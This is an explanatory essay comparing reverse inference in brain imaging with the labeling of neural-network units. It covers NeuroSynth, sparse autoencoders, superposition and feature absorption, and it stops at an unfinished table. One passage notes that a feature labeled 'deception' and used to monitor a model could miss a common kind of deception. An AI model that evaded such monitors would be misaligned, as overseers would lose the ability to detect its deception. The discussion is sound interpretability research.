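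Del Pinal and Nathan doubt Hutzler's formula, however. The evidence in the moral-dilemma study is a contrast between two tasks, with the amygdala responding more in one and not in the other. A formula that conditions on a single task and a single activation cannot represent this contrast. Entering both tasks and both results as separate facts produces a contradiction, because the amygdala is then both active and inactive. Del Pinal and Nathan instead condition on pairs of a task and the activation it produced.

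Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis. He wrote that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious, and that he regretted that reviewers had begun to use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy". But he objected that "in the wild reverse inference is rarely used within the same task", so researchers seldom have earlier results from similar tasks to draw on. Some applied researchers have adopted the condition anyway. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a guide for marketing research, treats the prior probability of a mental process as always relative to the task.

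For a unit in a neural network, the kind of input corresponds to the task in Hutzler's argument. If a neuron fires on both Canada and ice hockey, its firing is poor evidence of Canada in sports news, but may be excellent evidence in a collection of tax treaties, where hockey is never mentioned. Hutzler's argument would justify a label such as "Canada, in legal text", but labels in public directories rarely include such a condition.

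### A hypothesis to test or a conclusion to accept

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two uses of reverse inference, which Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022) separate in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. Both are forms of abduction, reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. In the weak form, brain activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing. In the strong form, the researcher accepts the hypothesis because it explains the activity better than the available alternatives.

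Weak reverse inference can be useful even where regions have many functions. In one example, researchers measured the thickness of the cortex in 301 people with an unusual number of sex chromosomes. They then looked up which mental functions the literature connects with the affected regions, and found emotion, pain and inhibition for regions that had thickened, and vision, movement, arithmetic and attention for regions that had thinned. The researchers offered these functions as candidates to test in later imaging studies.

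The search can also lead to a concept not in the database. Another team found that one part of the premotor cortex was active in tasks on long-term memory, imagined scenes and deception. No existing category covered all three, so the team speculated that the region handles sequences. McCaffrey and Machery warn against the related habit of inferring mental processes directly from statistical summaries of brain activity. They call it reification, because it treats a mathematical abstraction as a real psychological entity.

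Strong reverse inference needs more than comparative evidence, because the best available explanation may still be bad if nobody has thought of the right one. Philosophers call this the problem of the best of a bad lot. In *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024) conclude that we can't accept or reject such inferences wholesale and have to judge each on its merits.

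An automatic labeling pipeline uses weak reverse inference to propose labels. If someone searches a directory of these labels for "deception" and steers a model with the matching units, they are treating the proposals as conclusions.

### NeuroSynth and the pain dispute

Neuroscientists also tried to strengthen reverse inference with more data. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues released NeuroSynth in 2011, and it has grown to cover more than 14,000 studies. A program automatically extracts the brain coordinates that each article reports as active and the terms that the article uses at least once per thousand words. A term such as "pain" stands in for the mental process it names.

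For every term and every point in the brain, NeuroSynth estimates P(active | term) from articles that use the term and P(active | no term) from articles that do not. It then applies Bayes' theorem with a prior probability of 0.5 for every term, because some topics are far more popular with researchers than others. The resulting map shows, for each point, the probability of the term given activation there, under that prior. The site used to call these reverse inference maps and now calls them association tests.

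In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is "selective for pain". Many experiments activate the dACC, and neuroscientists had proposed that it handles conflict between responses, executive control or the detection of important events. Lieberman and Eisenberger compared pain with those three alternatives at eight points in the region and found that pain had the strongest association at all eight. Pain also had a stronger association than any of the more than 3,000 other terms in the database.

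This was the kind of argument the defenders recommend, because it named rival hypotheses and used a large body of data. Yarkoni, who created the database, rejected it in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, objecting that most of the analysis compared pain with only three groups of terms. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that those groups each contained a mix of terms. The terms for the detection of important events included "visual" and "auditory", which appear in articles about almost anything people see or hear.

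Yarkoni's more serious objection was that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by z-score, which measures how sure one can be that an association exists. A z-score rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the association, so a higher z-score need not mean a stronger association. This objection also applies to the comparison with all 3,000 terms. Asked how much one can infer from dACC activity in a particular study about whether pain was present, Yarkoni answered "almost nothing". Lieberman replied at length on his blog, and Yarkoni answered him in *Still not selective*. In 2016 Tor Wager and other prominent neuroscientists published a rebuttal, to which Lieberman and his colleagues responded.

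Critics also sorted the database's studies by hand, using titles and abstracts instead of word counts. When a study reported dACC activity, the probability that it concerned pain was 12 percent, compared with 19 percent for attention, 12 percent each for emotion and memory, and 8 percent for language.

Whether that defeats the pain hypothesis depends on which question one asks. In NeuroSynth's automatic count, 3.5 percent of studies mention pain often and 16 percent mention memory. Setting these beside the hand-sorted figures gives a rough comparison.

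| | Pain | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all studies | 3.5% | 16% |
| Share of studies with dACC activity | 12% | 12% |
| Effect of dACC activity on the probability | multiplies it by 3.4 | multiplies it by 0.75 |

The two rows of shares come from different sorting methods, so the last row is only approximate. If it is roughly right, dACC activity is about 4.6 times as likely in a pain study as in a memory study, so Machery's ratio clearly favors pain. Yet a study with dACC activity is no more likely to concern pain than memory, and most probably concerns neither. Lieberman and Eisenberger could therefore be right that pain has an unusually strong link with the region but wrong that researchers can infer pain from activity there.

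Calzavarini and Cevolani trace much of the dispute to this ambiguity. Yarkoni ranks hypotheses by their probability given the activation, whereas Poldrack used the Bayes factor, which measures how much the activation raises a hypothesis's probability. The difference doesn't show in NeuroSynth because it gives every term the same prior, which makes the two rankings coincide. Calzavarini and Cevolani think Yarkoni's pessimism is premature because neuroscientists have never settled which measure to use.

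In a later project, *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) used the scans themselves instead of word counts. They combined 30 studies, with 837 subjects and 196 experimental conditions, and labeled each condition with terms from an agreed list, such as "faces", "words" or "left hand". They then trained classifiers to predict the terms from brain activity and tested them on studies left out of the training. The classifiers could identify the terms in tasks they had not been trained on.

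A classifier trained to tell "right hand" from everything else will typically label left-hand movements "right hand" too, because most of its counterexamples involve no hands. Varoquaux and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on pairs of similar labels, such as right hand against left hand, and combined the results.

### Doubts about both directions of inference

*Reverse Inference in Neuropsychology* (Glymour and Hanson, 2016) criticizes the use of single brain regions as the unit of analysis. If a region takes part in many processes, a better comparison between two of them does not make the region more selective. The paper proposes inferring mental processes from activity across networks of regions, which may be more selective than any one region. The neuroscientist Michael Anderson doubts that networks will help, since they too can have several functions. McCaffrey and Machery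 consider that doubt speculative until someone has measured how selective networks are.

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which activity in a region reliably indicates a mental process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity indicates the process because the region carries it out. Doctors diagnose diabetes from a blood protein, hemoglobin A1C, that reflects the disease without causing it. Brain activity could be an equally good marker of a mental process that happens in another region. If region A carries out the process and always activates region B, activity in B predicts the process as well as activity in A does.

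Weiskopf criticizes a later argument by the same two defenders, Del Pinal and Nathan. *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes inferences based on the location of brain activity from inferences based on its patterns. In the pattern-based kind, a researcher trains a classifier, or decoder, on patterns of activity recorded across thousands of points in the brain while people do known tasks, then uses it to identify what they are doing. The comparison takes place within one experiment, so this method avoids the problem of regions that do different things in different experiments.

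Weiskopf grants that decoders can be very good at prediction, but they use any activity that helps. If two tasks call for different button presses, a decoder can distinguish them by activity in the motor cortex, even if the tasks were meant to study something else. It can even give a region with no information about the task twice as much weight as the informative region, because the two share noise that the decoder can then subtract. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, adds that classifiers have no built-in causal direction and can predict causes from effects as well as effects from causes. Better data or a closer comparison between rival hypotheses can therefore improve prediction without showing what the active region does.

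In her October 2025 talk *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that reverse inference is "overly maligned" and that forward inference, which most neuroscientists consider straightforward, has worse problems than they recognize. She ties the problems of both to cognitive ontology, the list of mental processes that researchers assume exist.

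In forward inference, experimenters usually look for the activity that belongs to a process by comparing two tasks that are supposed to differ only in that process and subtracting one scan from the other. A known weakness of this method is that if adding the process also changes how people do the rest of the task, the difference between the scans includes those changes. The error carries over to every reverse inference, because P(active | X) and P(active | Y) both come from forward inference.

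Researchers who study neural networks avoid some of this difficulty. They can tell from an image whether it contains a curve, without guessing which mental process a task engages. The difficulty remains for labels such as "deception" or "uncertainty", because people may disagree about which texts qualify, or the label may refer to something the model is doing rather than to anything in the text.

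### Seven arguments for curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the most thorough defense of a label on a network unit. It argues that each neuron in a family within InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves at a particular orientation. The claim was contentious because many researchers believed that such networks respond mainly to texture. The essay supports it with seven arguments, each of which counts against a different rival explanation.

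1. Images that a program generated to make a neuron fire as much as possible reliably showed a curve. This counts against the idea that the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs.
2. The photographs that most activated each neuron showed curves at the expected orientation, and those with moderate activations showed imperfect curves or slightly different orientations. The artificial images were therefore not a freak result with no bearing on natural ones.
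3. The researchers drew curves with different orientations, degrees of bend and backgrounds. The neurons fired near their preferred orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. This eliminates the closest rivals, a line detector and a corner detector.
4. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. It would be odd for neurons that responded to unrelated objects to hand over in this way.
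5. The connections from earlier layers amount to a recognizable method for detecting curves, assembled from simpler detectors. The researchers saw no sign of a second route by which something else could make the neurons fire, although they could not explain many of the smaller connections.
6. Later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect. The activation is thus not an idle by-product that the network ignores.
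7. The researchers set the connections of a new circuit by hand, following their account of how the originals work, and it behaved much like them. That would be unlikely if the account were only a plausible story about the connections.

Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so three such results that each favor curves over a rival by a factor of 4 together favor them by a factor of 64. The seven arguments are only partly independent. The first four all rely on activations, and the hand-built circuit relies on the same reading of the connections as the fifth argument. But a mistake in the choice of photographs would not also make the connections misleading, so the activation evidence and the connection evidence support each other in a way that more photographs could not.

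The evidence supports the claims that curves make the neurons fire, that each neuron prefers a certain orientation, and that any other causes are rare or weak. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every other cause, and the neurons might still fire on some rare stimulus of another kind.

### The rivals of a typical neuron label

Few labels have been tested in anything like this way. The simulation score of Bills and colleagues in effect compares a label with no label. A high score shows that the label predicts the activations in the test excerpts, but another label might predict them just as well.

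The five random excerpts in each test seldom help to separate similar labels. If a neuron labeled "Canada" fires on any cold northern country, excerpts about Canada fit both descriptions, and so do excerpts about cooking, since both descriptions predict no firing there. Only an excerpt about somewhere like Norway or Finland could distinguish them. If one excerpt in a thousand does so, five random excerpts will include one about 0.5 percent of the time, so the wrong label would usually pass. Some later labeling systems write or select inputs to separate rival labels.

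Choi and colleagues compared 25 candidate labels for each neuron and kept the best one. This protects against a badly worded label but not against a mistake that all 25 share, which is likely if one model wrote them all from similar excerpts.

Network Dissection made the widest comparison, since it compared all the concepts in its vocabulary as possible labels for each unit, but it could not choose the right label if the vocabulary did not contain it.

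## The view that neurons are the wrong unit to label

Some units fire on several unrelated things, so no single concept is the right label for them, and comparing rival labels doesn't help. Many interpretability researchers thought that a neuron's firing is weak evidence for any one concept because neurons are the wrong parts to label. On their view, reverse inference would be sound if it started from parts that each respond to one thing.

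### Neurons that fire on unrelated things

Olah and colleagues, who defended the curve detectors, also describe a neuron in the same image classifier that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that a program generated to make the neuron fire showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature that people might have overlooked. Such neurons also make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between them could stand for 25 different relations.

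Language models have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If such a neuron fired equally often on all four, the probability of any one of them, given that the neuron fired, would be only 25 percent.

Researchers can also start from a concept and ask how many neurons they need to detect it. Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for this in 2023, called sparse probing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A researcher trains a linear probe on all the units in a layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then keeps the k units with the largest weights and trains a new probe on those alone. If one neuron does nearly as well as the whole layer, it is a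 good candidate for the label. If the probe keeps improving as k grows, information about the concept lies in several neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition explains how a concept can be spread over several neurons while each neuron responds to several concepts. When a network has more features than neurons, it can't give each feature a neuron of its own, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens instead, using very small networks and artificial data. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

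h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. One such triangle is

A = (0.87, 0.50), B = (−0.87, 0.50), C = (0, −1)

where the two numbers are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2. To recover A, the network multiplies the two activations by 0.87 and 0.50, adds the results and sets anything negative to zero. It recovers B and C in the same way with their own pairs of numbers. The table shows what happens when b is zero and each feature that is present has a value of 1.

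| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Neuron 2 fires equally strongly on A and on B, so a researcher can't tell from its firing which one is present. The researcher can tell from the two neurons together, because neuron 1 is positive for A and negative for B. The layer therefore carries information that neither neuron carries alone.

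This arrangement causes errors only when features occur together, so it suits rare features. Suppose each feature is present in a share p of inputs, independently of the others. Two features together produce a squared error of 0.5, and all three produce an error of 3 because their directions cancel out. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative, giving A and B a neuron each and always guessing the average value, p, for C, has an average error of p(1 − p).

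If each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, the triangle's error is 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each is present in half of inputs, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The two errors are equal when each feature is present in one third of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks they trained. A network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when features were common, and began to store the others when features were rare. The researchers cautioned that it was unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

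Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which very few neurons, or only one, could fire at a time, but many neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a network whose single neuron either fires or doesn't. The text is always one of four equally common kinds, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network predicts that kind's next word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they could not prevent the problem by changing the network's design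 and would have to look for better units in existing networks.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of better units

If features are directions that overlap, a researcher needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them while it learns to turn a layer's activations φ(x) into feature activations fᵢ(x) (the encoder) and back into a reconstruction φ̂(x) (the decoder). Training adjusts the feature directions and the other parameters in both steps to make the following loss small, averaged over many inputs:

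L = ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature activations, weighted by λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some later designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input.

Many features can be recovered from fewer neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Otherwise, many combinations of features could produce the same activations. In the triangle example, an SAE with the directions A, B and C would have three features, each firing on one thing, although the layer has only two neurons.

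The loss doesn't measure what a feature means or what the network does with it. An SAE could therefore reach a low loss with features that nobody can label, or that have no effect on the output, so researchers have to check for both problems separately.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues ran such a check on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on its activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages. Arabic letters have their own range of character codes, so a program could score how strongly each token indicated Arabic script without anyone judging the examples by eye.

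They first tested specificity, or how often the text is in Arabic script when the feature fires, which is the label's recall. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share depends on how strongly the feature fires. The Bayes factors in the table follow from these shares.

| Activation of the feature | Share of tokens in Arabic script | Bayes factor |
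|---|---|---|
| barely above zero | 25% | about 260 |
| any level above zero | 81% | about 3,300 |
| above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

Poldrack's Bayes factor for Broca's area and language was 2.3. A feature with a Bayes factor of 3,300 for Arabic script provides much stronger evidence, but the base rate still matters. In a corpus with a tenth as much Arabic script, the text would be Arabic only about 30 percent of the time when the feature fired.

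The feature did less well on sensitivity, which corresponds to label precision and measures whether the feature fires whenever Arabic script is present. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places. The model's vocabulary also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score, which reflects both kinds of error.

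The third test was of the feature's downstream effect. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, more so where the feature had been more active. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced text that fit the label. These effects were independent evidence for the label because the SAE's training used no information about the model's output.

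They then checked whether they could have found the feature by looking at neurons. Across all neurons, only one of the top 20 activating examples was in Arabic script. The neuron whose activation was most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a matching feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

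Few labels have passed so many tests, but Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to test. A feature for text about fantasy games would be harder to test, because no simple program can recognize such text. Even among the features they chose, the correlation with the program's score varied, from 0.8 for DNA sequences to 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They thought the base64 figure was low mostly because their program also counted other kinds of code as base64.

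To get a more typical picture, one of the researchers rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored weak and strong activations separately. A score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not even guess what it responded to. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The features captured most, but not all, of what the layer did. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit that the layer gave its predictions. An SAE with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5 percent.

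### Features with exceptions

The missed instances of "al-" were an example of a wider problem. Chanin and colleagues studied it with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and a published set of SAEs for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe.

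In an SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the label's precision and recall, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fired instead.

For this word, feature 1085 supplied the "starts with S" information in place of feature 6510. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction,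 zeroing the feature had little effect.

They call this feature absorption, and the SAE's loss explains it. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the model's activation on that word is s + t. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly in two ways.

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Sum of activations |
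|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | fires at 1, with direction s | fires at 1, with direction t | 2 |
| With absorption | does not fire | fires at 1, with direction s + t | 1 |

Both have a reconstruction error of zero, but absorption halves the sparsity penalty on this word. (Many SAEs require directions of length 1. The "short" feature then has to fire at 1.41, and the penalty is still lower.) Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose a share p of inputs has both the broad and the narrow feature, a share q has only the broad one, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two features then contribute

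p(2 − δ) + q

to the average sparsity penalty, which falls as δ rises. In their simulation, the broad feature was present in 25 percent of inputs and the narrow one in 5 percent, always together with the broad one. Full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE they trained on this data did absorb the broad feature. A weaker form appeared even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5 percent of the time.

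Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates how common it is, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over.

When feature 6510 fires, a researcher has good reason to think that the word starts with S, but because of absorption, the word may also start with S when the feature doesn't fire. Top-activating examples can't reveal these misses, because they include only inputs on which the unit fires. If someone used a feature labeled "deception" to monitor a model, it might be right nearly every time it fired and still miss a common kind of deception that had a narrower feature of its own.

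Researchers have proposed several new designs to prevent absorption and still measure it with the first-letter test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges features in a hierarchy, follows the original procedure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of related concepts.

### No single list of features

The features that an SAE finds also depend on its size. In one of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found two features for the letter L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A base64 feature in one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs became three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It does less harm than absorption, because each narrower feature can still have an accurate label. But whether a network has one unit for L or two then depends on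 the SAE size that the researcher chose before training.

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would recover the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

To test completeness, they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others repeated information the smaller SAE already had, and these made the reconstruction worse unless its corresponding features were removed.

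Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be divided by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages features that combine concepts in this way. Suppose a network stores three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each color and each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. The larger SAE is sparser, but its "blue square" feature doesn't show that the network stores color and shape separately.

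Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. This is reasonable when an SAE is used as a tool, but it weakens the claim that a label names something the network represents. The label "blue square" may describe every input on which a feature fires, but the feature may still exist only because the SAE was large enough to include it.

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random initialization. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but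 does not give a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

This seems to conflict with the Arabic-script feature, which appeared even in a separately trained model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests how both can be true. It compares many SAEs and finds that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The others have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of spelling or form. As a group, they tend to lie in the same small region of the activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. A sensible precaution would be to train two SAEs and trust labels more when their features appear in both, but few labels in public directories come with such a check.

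### Several labels for one unit

Researchers can give each unit several labels instead of looking for units with one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for both neurons and SAE features. For each unit, the method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of its activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group from 20 excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and words such as "a" and "an". If a unit has only one meaning, its five labels should be nearly the same.

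A language model writes new texts that fit a label, and the label's score is the probability that such a text activates the unit more than an ordinary text does. A useless label scores 0.5. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues' pipeline. But picking the best of five raises the score of any set of labels. The researchers also gave neurons other neurons' labels, and the table shows the results.

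| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five randomly chosen wrong labels scored about as well as the older pipeline's single label. PRISM's labels do contain information, since they beat the random ones in both columns, but its average label is no better than the older pipeline's, so the gain comes from taking the best of five labels.

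A list of labels also supports a weaker conclusion. In the triangle example, neuron 2 has the accurate label "A or B", so when it fires, a researcher can conclude only that at least one of the two is present. To tell which, the researcher needs other evidence, such as the kind of text, as in Hutzler's argument about tasks, or the activation of another neuron.

SAE features scored lower than neurons on the same tests. The best of five labels scored 0.57 for SAE features of GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for those of a Gemma model, well below the neurons of GPT-2 XL and below those of a Llama model, which scored 0.71. This is the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues found. The comparison is imperfect because the neurons and SAE features came from different models. The method also ranks excerpts by a unit's average activation over 512 tokens, which may suit a neuron better than an SAE feature that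 fires on one or two tokens. Still, the result shows that the advantage of SAE features depends on how researchers produce and score the labels.

SAE features can have several meanings too. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many features fire on more than one pattern, so its labeling system keeps several candidate labels for each one. One feature of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fires strongly on the word "terrestrial" and weakly on "aquatic" when the two appear in the same list.

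### Confidence in SAEs in 2025 and 2026

Enthusiasm for SAEs peaked after May 2024, when Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For most of the following year, many researchers treated interpretability and SAEs as nearly the same subject.

Confidence fell quickly in 2025. Leask and colleagues published their doubts early in the year, as did Paulo and Belrose. By the end of March, a team at Google DeepMind had reported discouraging results with SAE features on shifted data, and Anthropic had largely moved on to related methods such as transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of one part of the network from that part's input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than only a state. In December 2025, a group led by Neel Nanda, one of Leask's co-authors, argued that efforts to fully reverse-engineer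 networks had made too little progress and that researchers should turn to more practical goals.

Much of the 2026 research on SAEs tries to measure or repair known faults, such as absorption and dependence on the random seed. Few researchers now defend the idea that an SAE lists a network's true features. Many still use SAEs to explore a model and suggest hypotheses, which is close to the role that Poldrack gave reverse inference. Labeling transcoder features also requires reverse inference, because they come without names. Neuronpedia labels them from top-activating examples, as it does SAE features.

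## The view that a representation must be used

Closer comparisons and better units strengthen the inference from firing to a concept, but some researchers think neither can establish that a unit represents the concept. Suppose a neuron fires on every mention of Canada and on nothing else, but its connections to all later neurons have a weight of zero. Its label precision and label recall are both 1, yet the network would produce the same output without it. On this view, the neuron carries information about Canada but doesn't represent Canada, because nothing in the network uses the information.

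Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) define a representation in the brain as a pattern of activity whose function is to convey information about the world to later regions, which use it to produce successful behavior. A record of firing, however long, can show that the activity carries this information but not that later regions use it.

### The decoder's dictum

A well-developed form of this argument concerns neuroscientists' decoders, which identify what a person sees or does from brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if a researcher can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They reconstruct the case for the dictum in four steps.

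1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about what the person saw.
2. If the brain represents that information in a code, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier adds up weighted activity, roughly as a neuron does with its inputs. Whatever a linear classifier can extract is therefore available to the brain too.

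Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Neuroscientists already distrusted more powerful, nonlinear classifiers because they can extract information that the brain could not. Linear classifiers are also "greedy" because, as Weiskopf says, they use any difference that helps them classify, whether or not the brain uses it.

The visual system provides test cases for decoding because its organization is well known. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one experiment a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent accuracy from V5/MT+. A slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions appears to explain the result. Decoding can also fail where a representation exists. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show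 that certain regions strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI scans of the same regions.

One could also ask for a link to behavior. In an experiment on recognizing shapes, a classifier could decode a shape's category from activity in either of two parts of the visual cortex. In one part, decoding worked only when people answered correctly. In the other, it worked either way, which suggests that people's answers did not depend on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They want a psychological model that predicts behavior from the structure of the activity. In one example, people categorized an image faster when the activity pattern it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary between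 categories, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

The criticism applies more strongly to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than to neurons. A neuron's activation goes directly to the next layer, so it is at least in a format that the network can use. An SAE is closer to the neuroscientist's classifier, because the network itself never computes the SAE's feature activations. A feature may predict a concept very well even if no later layer uses it.

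### From information to computational role

Hu and colleagues break the step from observation to mechanism into a series of questions. After establishing that a component carries information, a researcher should ask whether the network uses that information, what computational role the component plays, and how the roles of different components fit together. Answering one question does not answer the next. They cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In other experiments, how accurately a probe could read a property did not track how much the model's behavior depended on it.

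To find out whether a network uses information, researchers usually remove or change it and see whether later activations or the output change as expected. To identify the information's role as well, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and using that to make predictions, including where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. For example, if a neuron represents Canada, setting it to zero should make the model less likely to answer "Ottawa" when asked for the country's capital, but should not change its answers about recipes. If the model gets worse at everything, the neuron affects performance, but probably not by representing Canada.

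### Selective units that networks can do without

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average over all other classes, μ_rest. Their index was

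selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with an average activation of 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then ablated units, holding one at a time at zero, and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

| Network | Relation between selectivity and damage from ablation |
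|---|---|
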